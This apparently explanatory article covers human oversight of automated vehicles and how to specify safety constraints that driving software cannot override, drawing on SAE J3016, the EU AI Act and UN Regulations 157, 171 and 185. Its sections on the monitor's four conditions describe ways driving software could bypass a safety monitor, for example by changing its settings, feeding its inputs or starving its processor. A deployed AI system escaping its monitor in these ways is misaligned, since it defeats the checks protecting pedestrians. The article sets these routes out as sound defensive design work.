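# Human oversight and non-overridable constraints in automated driving

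## How automated driving divides control between people and software

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of a human driver's work on public roads. It ranges from features that hold a car in its lane while the driver watches to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People and software share control in all of these vehicles, but in very different proportions. Lawmakers have two remedies for software that drives badly: a person who can watch and intervene, and a built-in constraint, which limits the vehicle's behaviour whatever the driving software proposes. The EU's AI Act, for instance, mentions constraints that a system itself cannot override.

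Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE is a professional body and its document imposes no requirements, but several of the definitions reappear almost word for word in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Work on a new edition of the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, began in August 2023, so a specification should name the edition whose terms it uses.

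### The driving task

A person who drives to work chooses a route, decides when to overtake, and makes hundreds of small corrections with the wheel and pedals. SAE International counts the overtaking and the corrections as part of the driving task (in regulations, the "dynamic driving task"), which includes all the real-time steering, braking, accelerating, watching, signalling and manoeuvre planning that a vehicle needs in traffic, but not the choice of destination. The European Commission distinguishes "operational" functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, which happen over milliseconds, from "tactical" functions, such as choosing a lane, which happen over seconds.

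An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts briefly in a dangerous situation and does not change the driver's role. In an ordinary car, emergency braking is a second system that can brake when the driver does not. In a vehicle with an ADS, SAE International treats emergency braking as part of the ADS. Its vocabulary therefore leaves open whether a driverless vehicle has a separate system that can brake when the driving software does not.

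### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

A car with an automated driving system is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead. The car covers v = 13.9 metres each second, and if it brakes at a = 7 m/s² it needs v²/2a, or 13.8 metres, to stop. That leaves about 16 metres, which the car covers in just under 1.2 seconds. The brakes must take hold within that time for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

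The chain starts at the sensors. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed, and many vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns these measurements into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead crossing at walking pace, with a confidence value attached. Prediction software estimates where she could be over the next few seconds and assigns probabilities to her stopping and to her continuing to walk. Planning software compares paths and speeds for the car against those predictions and selects one, in this case full braking in lane. Control software converts the plan into a brake pressure and a steering angle, and the actuators (the brakes and the steering motor) carry it out. This loop repeats many times a second.

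A mistake early in the chain affects the later steps. If the perception software merges the pedestrian with the outline of the van, the planner receives a description of an empty lane, and even a planner that works correctly will keep the car at 50 km/h.

People can change what the vehicle does at several points. Someone in the driver's seat can press the brake pedal, which takes effect after the planning is over. A person outside the vehicle usually acts earlier, on the information that the planner uses. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. This works because the vehicle has already stopped, as nobody could do all of that in 1.2 seconds.

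A built-in constraint fits most naturally between the planner and the actuators. There, a separate component called a safety monitor checks each proposed action against the constraints. If the planner proposes only gentle braking, the monitor can reject the proposal under a rule about stopping distance and apply full braking. But to do this, the monitor needs the pedestrian's position. If it relies on the same perception software that missed her, it will pass the planner's proposal as harmless.

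A software update from the manufacturer changes how the car responds to the pedestrian long before the pedestrian appears. Engineers might raise the perception software's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian, so that cars stop braking for shadows. Every updated car may then report some real pedestrians a little later, and at 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in each tenth of a second. An update can also rewrite the constraint itself, so the company that wrote a limit may still be able to change it even when the driving software cannot.

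### Modular software and single learned models

The chain just described is found in modular driving software, where separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning and pass each other results that an engineer can read, such as a list of objects or a chosen path. Some developers instead train a single large neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the car. Training adjusts the network until its paths resemble recorded human driving, score well in simulation, or both. The network computes with long arrays of numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning. Many designs fall between the two, such as a single network that developers also train to produce a readable list of objects.

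In modular software, an engineer can place a check at each handover between modules, for example to reject any plan that passes within a metre of a listed pedestrian. With a single learned model, the only place certain to allow a check is the final path, which does not contain the pedestrian's position. The monitor has to get that position elsewhere, probably from its own detection software and perhaps from its own sensors. This costs money, but it avoids a problem with modular software, where engineers may be tempted to let the monitor use the existing object list, and it then inherits the list's errors.

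### Where an ADS may drive, and how it stops

Developers design an ADS to work in a particular set of roads, weather, times and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). One of SAE International's examples is low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. All the conditions have to hold at once, so such a freeway in heavy fog is outside the domain.

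According to SAE International, features at Levels 3 and 4 (explained below) monitor the limits of their own ODD and prevent operation outside them. This is a kind of built-in constraint, but a weak one, because the ADS itself determines when a change in conditions is serious enough to require a response. For example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines may drive for a while without them by following a map or the car in front, and request help only when the gap lasts too long, which is sensible engineering.

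When an ADS cannot continue, it tries to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the failure and the road, the vehicle may leave the active lanes or stop where it is. SAE International distinguishes this from a failure mitigation strategy, which brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path after a catastrophic event, such as complete loss of power, has disabled the ADS, or after a person has failed to respond to a request to take over. SAE assigns that stop to the vehicle rather than the ADS, so this protection has to work without the driving system.

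### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the software can drive anywhere a typical driver could). The debate centers on Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who watches the road and who must respond to a failure.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and accelerating | Driving feature | ADS | ADS |
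| Watching the road | Driver | ADS | ADS |
| Responding when something fails | Driver | Fallback user | ADS |
| Person in the driver's seat | Driver | Fallback user | Passenger |

At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must notice problems without any warning from it. The plain-language page *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a person who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

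At Level 3, the fallback user (SAE's "fallback-ready user") need not watch the road but must take over when the ADS issues a request. SAE International calls this state receptivity and compares it to that of a person who can react to a fire alarm without having listened for it. The ADS keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. The fallback user must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. Some Level 3 features can reach a minimal risk condition on their own when the road has a clear shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot do so every time.

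At Level 4, the ADS handles its own failures within its ODD. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. If the feature works only on motorways, the car can prompt the passenger to resume driving near the exit, but it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the passenger does not take over.

A feature's automation level describes what its manufacturer intended. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively establish the level, and that poor performance by the system or the user does not automatically change it. A fallback user who falls asleep is still formally the fallback user. Companies also have a financial incentive to declare a lower level. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman notes that many US state laws apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by keeping a person involved and declaring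 the vehicle Level 2. He calls the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". The advertised level is therefore close to useless as evidence for a claim about a constraint, because it assigns tasks to the person and the system without showing that either can perform them.

### The people around the vehicle

One person can be the driver, the fallback user and the passenger at different points in the same trip. For example, someone who drives to the motorway, switches on a Level 4 feature and takes over again at the exit is a driver, then a passenger, then a driver again.

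A remote operator is a person outside the vehicle who answers its requests, authorises manoeuvres or orders a stop. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, where a person gives information or advice and the ADS keeps driving, from remote driving, where a person steers and brakes in real time from elsewhere. The distinction matters for a constraint because advice passes through the ADS, while remote steering may bypass it. The European Commission's regulation, as worded in 2022, allows a "remote intervention operator" to order the vehicle to stop safely or to confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes at standstill, but not to drive. After an emergency stop, the operator may also request a move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h.

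A fleet operator runs the vehicles as a service. Its work includes checking that each vehicle is fit to go out, dispatching it, arranging remote assistance, and dealing with police and emergency crews. It can also exercise control by keeping a vehicle with a dirty sensor in the depot, a crude method that is often effective.

The manufacturer has the most control. It sets the operational design domain (ODD), assigns the automation level, defines proper use and writes the updates. It can alter every stage of the chain in every vehicle of the type, while a driver or remote operator influences one vehicle at a time, through the pedals or buttons the design provides.

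### Approval before sale, and the American alternative

In Europe, an authority establishes that a vehicle meets the technical rules before it is sold, through a process called type approval. The authority examines one vehicle type and issues a certificate that covers the vehicles built to that type. For a fully automated vehicle, the manufacturer submits a description of the automated driving system, including its sensors, software architecture and safety concept, and the authority or its technical service assesses it. Because these systems are so complex, the European Commission judged it necessary to supplement performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also gives the approval-relevant software an identification number, because a certificate for one version is little evidence that the next version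 complies.

Under a 1958 UN agreement, manufacturers work to a common set of regulations and participating countries recognise the resulting approvals, according to the European Commission (2025). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, but the legal procedure for adding it to that set is still under way. The United Nations (2026) circulated the text on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, which counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

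Manufacturers in the United States do not need type approval before selling a vehicle. They certify for themselves that it meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards, tests vehicles on the market, investigates defects and can order recalls. A European authority can therefore demand evidence for a built-in constraint before the first sale, while the American regulator might not examine the constraint until the vehicles are on the road.

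### Duties and vehicle properties

Under either system, lawmakers and manufacturers can respond to a risk by giving someone a duty: the driver must supervise, the fallback user must take over, or the remote operator must order a stop. Such a duty settles who answers for a crash, but it does not lengthen the 1.2 seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian or supply a brake command that the software left out. Koopman puts human response times at a fraction of a second in the best case and tens of seconds when a situation needs thought. He doubts that any supervisor will be ready to brake at the thousandth stop sign after the car has stopped correctly at 999. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes people who remain technically "in the loop", or legally liable, but cannot effectively steer the system. To protect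 the pedestrian, engineers must build a vehicle that makes the duty possible to fulfil, for example by warning a person early enough to act, or one that makes the duty unnecessary, for example by including a monitor that brakes without waiting for anybody.

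## Read the EU AI Act's requirement and define "cannot be overridden"

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions limits that a system cannot override, but it provides weaker support than it seems to for specifying a monitor that brakes without waiting for a person. The phrase is in the Act's preamble, and the Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. The Act also doesn't define "overridden", so engineers have to define it themselves.

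### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act's detailed design requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. In the Act's terms, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. The main oversight rule, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

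- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

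These abilities suit a system that hands its output to a person, such as a program that scores loan applications, because a clerk can doubt the score and reject it. A driverless taxi's output is a brake pressure and a steering angle, renewed many times a second, and the car acts on each one before anyone could disagree. Stopping the taxi is also harder. Switching off the loan program leaves it in a safe state, but a taxi on a motorway may have to steer out of traffic first, so its stop button sends a request to some part of the vehicle that can still drive. A remote operator's power to stop the taxi therefore depends on the hardware and software that carry out the order.

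According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a driverless taxi, the deployer would be the fleet operator. A family car would have no deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, contrasts the Act's clear aim of human oversight with its much less clear duties for those who use the systems.

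Neither article requires a built-in constraint. Article 14(3) comes closest by including the option of measures the provider builds into the system, but the article does not list what those measures might be.

### The constraint wording is in a recital

The wording about constraints comes from recital 73, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the Act and precede its articles. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures for a high-risk system should include, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". These measures should also guarantee that the system responds to the human operator and that its overseers are competent.

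A recital explains a law but imposes no duties. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one, and in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions that follow it. An authority that assesses a high-risk system could therefore use recital 73 to interpret the option of built-in measures in Article 14(3), and could ask a provider why its system has no constraint. The provider could answer that other measures control the risk equally well. The authority would struggle to reject the system for lacking a constraint, because only the recital mentions one.

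Before it drafted Article 14, the Commission listed operational constraints imposed at the design stage as one form of human oversight in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). One of its examples was a driverless car that always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle in front. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, examine the draft that followed in April 2021, in which Article 14 already required systems that people can effectively oversee. That draft included operational constraints in its preamble, and they remain in the preamble of the final Act.

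### How far the Act binds vehicles

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own law. Section B covers sectors such as aviation, rail and road vehicles, where the requirements are meant to be introduced through each sector's own legislation. The *Annex I* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the two main vehicle laws, Regulation 2018/858 on vehicle approval and Regulation 2019/2144 on general safety, as points 18 and 19.

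The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new Article 2(2), few provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, mainly the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing, and the Act's closing articles, most of which amend other laws. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to these products, so an authority cannot refuse to approve a car for breaching either one.

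The closing articles place a duty on the Commission instead. A paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 109* page is now part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the general safety law. It requires the Commission to take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act when it adopts technical rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components. A matching paragraph on the *Article 107* page covers rules that the Commission adopts under the vehicle-approval regulation. Section 2 includes Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in Section 3, so the Commission does not have to consider the deployer's duty to find competent people.

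A duty to take requirements into account allows the Commission to depart from them. The Digital Omnibus is stricter for machinery. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B but obliges the Commission to write the relevant high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. It sets no such deadline for vehicles. The Omnibus states that Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate equivalents of Articles 8 to 15, but that prediction is also in a recital.

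The duty to consider Article 14 has applied only since 27 July 2026. The Commission adopted its rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and will have to consider Article 14 when it next adopts or amends such rules. The new paragraph covers only implementing acts under Article 11 of the general safety regulation, but the Commission can also bring UN regulations into EU law through delegated acts under Article 4(3). If it brings in UN Regulation No. 185 that way, the paragraph does not oblige it to consider Article 14.

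The duty covers only AI systems that are safety components. Under the Omnibus's new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Driving software clearly meets the second test, though it does not obviously meet the first, since its purpose is to get the vehicle to its destination. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as automation and convenience, but this exclusion does not apply to driving software because its failure would endanger health and safety. A safety monitor easily meets the first test, but it may not count as an AI system if engineers write it as a few fixed rules.

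A manufacturer may still meet Article 14 in practice. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests that assess Section B products against Articles 8 to 15, if they first adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission of it. For now, a manufacturer that advertises a constraint as "compliant with the AI Act" is describing voluntary compliance.

### Oversight as an activity and as a property

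Article 14 requires the system to allow human oversight, and Article 26 requires someone to carry it out. Engineers need to treat these as separate requirements, because a vehicle can allow oversight when nobody is watching it, or can have someone watching who cannot stop it.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), an international technical specification, defines a system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. Engineers who follow the specification have to make the system's states observable and work out how control passes from one controller to another, what resources the transfer requires, and what happens if it goes wrong. A taxi that a remote operator can stop from a control room remains controllable when the operator is away from her desk. If the data link cannot carry a stop order, she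 cannot control the taxi even while she is supervising it.

The external agent may be a machine, so a safety monitor can qualify, depending on where the engineers draw the system's boundary. The monitor is inside the ADS but outside the driving software. The phrase "the system itself" in Recital 73 is ambiguous in the same way. If it means the whole ADS, the system overrides its own decision every time the monitor brakes. The sensible reading is that the software that proposes actions must not be able to override the constraint.

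Philosophers have proposed a wider account, called meaningful human control, which makes control a property of the whole arrangement of people, vehicle and institutions. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set it out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with autonomous weapons as a main concern, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues later applied it to driving. The account has two conditions:

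- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a taxi stops for school buses because its software detects flashing red lamps, while people want it to stop because children may be crossing. If the lamps have failed and the taxi drives on while children are visibly crossing, it has followed its rule but failed the tracking condition. The tracing condition can fail even when a constraint works perfectly, for instance if the constraint enforces a following distance that an engineer copied from an older model and nobody at the company can now explain.

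These conditions help a company decide what a constraint should contain and who should sign for it. They are harder to use as the checkable test an approval authority needs, because an arrangement can meet each condition to different degrees and the account gives no threshold at which control becomes meaningful.

### Whether a constraint counts as oversight

A sceptic can object that a constraint is not oversight if nobody is actively overseeing the system. A crash barrier keeps cars on a mountain road, but it does not supervise them. Overseeing something means watching it as it happens and being able to judge when it is going wrong. A constraint contains only judgements that engineers made months or years earlier, and it provides no protection in situations they failed to imagine. Article 14 supports this objection because it requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use.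 If a constraint alone counted as oversight, a company could also install a speed limit, dismiss its remote operators and report that human oversight is in place.

Human overseers sometimes cannot make a judgement in time. Nobody in a control room can decide anything in the 1.2 seconds before the car must brake for the pedestrian, so the realistic choice is between a judgement that people made earlier and whatever the driving software proposes. A constraint applies the earlier human judgement when it is needed. Recital 73 is compatible with this because it lists constraints alongside a responsive system and competent overseers, not as substitutes for them.

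The sceptic is right that "oversight" is the wrong word for a constraint. A constraint reduces the number of errors that overseers have to catch, but somebody still has to notice when the constraint is wrong. It is clearer to use "oversight" only for what people do and to make a separate claim about the constraint, with its own evidence, because a manufacturer that proves one claim has not proved the other.

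### Four conditions for a constraint that software cannot override

Computer security engineers faced a similar problem fifty years ago. Users with different security clearances shared one computer, and any of them might run a program designed to read another user's files. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or a piece of memory against a list of permissions. The mechanism that does the checking must always be invoked, must be tamperproof, and must be small enough that analysis and tests can cover it completely.

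Anderson's conditions suit driving software because he did not assume that the programs were well behaved. Even when a learned driving model is not hostile, engineers cannot predict everything it will propose, so they have to design the check as if the model might propose anything.

"Always invoked" means that every command to the brakes, steering and motor goes through the check, whatever mode the vehicle is in. Engineers can easily create exceptions without noticing, such as a parking mode with its own path to the steering motor, or a diagnostic tool that can release the brakes. A file monitor can wait for a request and keep the file safe by refusing it, but a moving car that gets no new command can keep rolling toward a pedestrian. The check must therefore run on its own clock, even when the driving software has crashed and sends no commands, and it needs a safer action ready to substitute.

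"Tamperproof" means that the driving software cannot switch off the monitor or change its code or settings. For example, if the monitor assumes a certain braking strength based on a road-condition setting, driving software that can change that setting to "dry road" can relax the constraint without changing the code. It could also effectively disable the monitor by occupying a processor they share.

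"Small enough to verify" means that people can check whether the constraint will hold. Engineers can examine a handful of comparisons exhaustively and sometimes prove them correct. They cannot currently do the same for a large neural network that recognises objects on the road, however well it scores in tests. A constraint that depends on such a network might hold in every case that arises, but nobody could show this to an approval authority in advance.

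Anderson's list has no condition about where the monitor's facts come from. The operating system he had in mind already tracks which program is requesting which file. A car's monitor needs facts about the street, and if the driving software supplies them, an error such as the missed pedestrian defeats the constraint without bypassing or altering the monitor. Vehicles therefore need a fourth condition, that the driving software must not produce, filter, select or delay the monitor's inputs.

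This independence cannot be total, because the driving software decides where the car goes and so affects what the sensors can detect. If the car follows closely behind a lorry, the lorry hides the road ahead from the car's sensors, including the monitor's. The manufacturer should state that the condition applies to the path that data takes from sensor to monitor.

The four conditions give a working definition. A built-in constraint is non-overridable by the driving software if:

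1. a check enforces it on every command to the actuators, and also when no command arrives;
2. the driving software cannot alter or disable the check or its settings;
3. the check is small enough for people to verify completely;
4. the driving software does not control the inputs that the check uses.

If the first, second or fourth condition fails, the driving software can bypass the constraint. If only the third fails, the constraint may be sound, but the manufacturer has no proof of it.

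### Other parties who can override a constraint

The definition needs the words "by the driving software" because people can also set a limit aside, and EU law requires that they be able to in some cases. Under the general safety regulation, a driver must be able to override a car's automatic emergency braking and to switch it off through a deliberate sequence of actions. The system then returns to normal at the next start. A driver may therefore be able to override a constraint that the software cannot. The same regulation requires that event data recorders, which store information about a crash, "cannot be deactivated", so lawmakers can evidently put an absolute limit into a binding article.

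A remote operator might authorise a manoeuvre that the constraint forbids. If the authorisation goes to the planning software, she cannot override the constraint, because the monitor still checks the resulting commands. She can override it if the design includes a separate channel that suspends the monitor. The manufacturer can send updates, so any claim about a constraint applies only to a particular version.

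An attacker may impersonate any of these people. Someone with workshop tools or a stolen key for signing updates may be able to override a monitor that the driving software cannot. An attacker could also shine a laser into the monitor's sensors, and the constraint would fail while all four conditions still held, because the driving software had done nothing. The conditions do help considerably in one case, when an attacker takes over only the driving software, because the attacker gains no more power over the brakes than that software already had.

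A specification should therefore name who can override a limit and who cannot. For example, it could read, "The driving software and the remote operator cannot override this limit. The person in the driver's seat can override it with the accelerator, and the manufacturer can override it with a signed update." This is longer than "non-overridable", but an assessor can test each part.

### Two examples: following distance and school buses

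The constraint in Example A requires the vehicle to keep enough distance to stop before it reaches whatever is ahead of it. Other road users can break this condition at any moment, for instance by stepping into the road five metres away, and no monitor can prevent that. Engineers should therefore write the constraint as an instruction to brake whenever the available distance is shorter than the distance needed to stop.

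Example B forbids passing a school bus that is stopped with its signals on. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lamps, because children may be crossing, and driverless taxis have broken this rule. B is the harder of the two constraints for a monitor, although a human driver would probably find it easier to obey, since she can recognise a school bus at a glance but has no precise idea of her stopping distance.

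| Condition | A: keep enough distance to stop | B: do not pass a stopped school bus with its signals on |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Compare speed and distance in every cycle | Check the planned path well ahead, because braking beside the bus is too late |
| Tamperproof | Protect the code and a few settings, such as the assumed braking strength | Protect the code, the recognition model and the traffic rules of each state |
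| Small enough to verify | A few lines of arithmetic | A short stopping rule, but a large model to recognise the bus and its signals |
| Inputs the driving software does not control | Wheel-speed sensors, and a radar or lidar that reports to the monitor | A camera and a recognition model that belong to the monitor |

Example A needs only quantities that sensors measure fairly directly. The monitor does not have to classify the object ahead as a pedestrian or a van, because the car should not hit either. The constraint still has weak points, because the monitor has to assume a value for the road's grip until the car brakes, and it has to determine whether an object is in the car's path or beside it. But engineers can state those assumptions and choose cautious values for them.

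Example B depends on what objects are and what they mean. The monitor has to recognise that a large yellow vehicle is a school bus, that it has stopped, and that its lamps are red and flashing, which requires several images over time. Radar cannot detect a lamp's colour. The monitor must also determine whether a median separates the car from the bus, since many states do not require oncoming traffic to stop when one does. "Pass" describes a manoeuvre that lasts several seconds, so the engineers have to decide when it begins.

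The main difficulty with B is that the third and fourth conditions conflict. The monitor needs its own recognition model so that the driving software does not control its inputs, which makes the monitor too large to verify. Engineers can keep it small by letting it read a message such as "school bus, signals on" from the driving software, but then the driving software controls the input. A second model reduces the risk provided that it makes different mistakes from the first, but two models trained on similar pictures may well miss the same bus in the same low sun.

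Engineers can avoid part of the conflict with a cruder rule, such as stopping the car for any large roadside vehicle showing flashing red lights. This makes recognition simpler but causes needless stops behind fire engines and recovery trucks, and stopping in moving traffic has its own risks. Someone would still have to show that the monitor detects the lights.

A manufacturer can make a defensible claim about B by splitting it into two parts. First, it can prove that the car stops whenever the monitor reports a bus with its signals on, provided the report comes early enough for the car to stop. Second, it must measure how often the monitor misses such a bus, testing with many buses, in rain, at dusk and from awkward angles, and should expect a rate above zero.

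## Sort the duties in vehicle regulations into those of people and those of the system

A manufacturer that has defined its constraint still has to meet the vehicle regulations, which mix human duties with vehicle properties, often in the same clause. A rule may require the driver to take over and the car to warn her first, without specifying what the car does if she ignores the warning. Such a rule relies on the driver, even though it looks like a safeguard.

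### Three questions for each clause

To sort the duties in a clause, a reader can ask who must act, what the vehicle must make possible for that person, and what the vehicle must do unaided. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code is a good clause to practice on because it covers all three in a few lines. If the self-driving technology fails, the human operator must take control. The vehicle must make this possible by alerting her and letting her take over through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. If she does not or cannot take control, the vehicle must be capable of coming to a complete stop. The clause does not specify where, so a car that stops in the middle lane of a freeway still complies.

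Human duties and vehicle requirements often come from different laws. Type-approval regulations bind manufacturers, because an authority can refuse to certify a car but cannot instruct its driver. Drivers get their duties from national traffic law, which in many countries follows UN conventions of 1949 and 1968. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, on the website NewlyPossible.org, notes that the 1968 convention now treats its requirement for a driver as satisfied while a compliant ADS is driving, without calling the ADS a driver. A reader who checks only one kind of law can miss a human duty set by traffic law, or may assume that the car supports that duty without checking the approval rules.

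### Regulation No. 171: driver assistance

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 features, which it calls driver control assistance systems. According to its introduction on EUR-Lex, these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver", who remains responsible for controlling the car. The driver must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

The vehicle must let the driver override the system at any time. It must also check that she is paying attention and warn her with increasing urgency if she isn't. If she still doesn't respond, the vehicle must stop itself. Stopping is the vehicle's duty, but it is triggered by the driver's failure to respond, not by a danger on the road.

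The driver's most important duty is to notice what the system has missed, and the vehicle can't help her much with this. It can't warn her about a pedestrian it has not detected. A camera can confirm that her eyes point at the road, but not that she has seen the pedestrian or understood that the car is not going to brake. A company therefore can't rely on Regulation No. 171 alone to show that people oversee its system.

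### Regulation No. 157: automated lane keeping

A driver using a Level 3 feature approved under UN Regulation No. 157 may look away from the road. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The driver's main duty is to take over when the car issues a "transition demand".

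To make this possible, the car must check that she is in her seat with her belt fastened, and look for signs that she is available, such as blinks or deliberate head movements. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two such signs have confirmed her availability within the last 30 seconds. These checks establish that she is awake, but not that she can take over in traffic.

After demanding that the driver take over, the car must keep driving while she responds, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. If she does not take over, it must begin a manoeuvre to stop, but must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand unless a severe failure forces it to act earlier. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Unlike Regulation No. 171, Regulation No. 157 therefore requires a vehicle that can drive at least that far without her.

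The original text also contains numbers that an engineer can test. For example, if a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The first term is the time margin that a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other vehicle's speed, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take hold. For a difference of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The regulation adds conditions about how visible the other vehicle's movement was, but a test track can reproduce all of them.

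Even these numbers do not cover every case. The regulation requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, although pedestrians should not be on such roads. The test does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because she is not in full view.

The Council of the European Union listed both regulations among those that WP.29, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, might amend in June 2026. A specification should therefore cite each regulation's number and series of amendments.

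### Regulation No. 185 and its twin: legal status

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on the same day in June 2026, but neither can yet bind a manufacturer on its own. UN News (2026) expected entry into force in roughly one month, which was too early because the objection period that the United Nations opened in July has to end first. The earliest Regulation No. 185 can enter into force is the end of January 2027, and it will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it from that date.

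The GTR is for countries such as the United States that do not use UN type approval. Before the vote, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the procedure in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each party to a separate 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of a GTR into its own rules, and a party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. Until a national regulator adopts GTR No. 26, a manufacturer's claim to comply with it is voluntary.

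Approval authorities may also have to start work without an agreed interpretation. According to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, WP.29 will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. If the regulation takes effect on schedule, it will have been in force for more than a month by then.

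### Features with and without a fallback user

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and quadricycles, and divides their automated features into two classes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not.

A fallback user must be qualified and able to drive, as well as take over on request, according to the SAE International definition used in Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025). With an ADSF-1 feature, the vehicle must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and one clause of Regulation No. 185 refers to whether she is looking at the area relevant to driving. If she does not respond, the vehicle must reach what the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition" by itself.

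An ADSF-2 feature must do the same without issuing a request to anyone. According to an SAE International proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both classes must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. SAE objected to the reading that the two classes call for different standards of stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the drafting experts recommended removing one explanation from the guidance because they had not fully explored how the two classes differ when they fall back to the stopped state.

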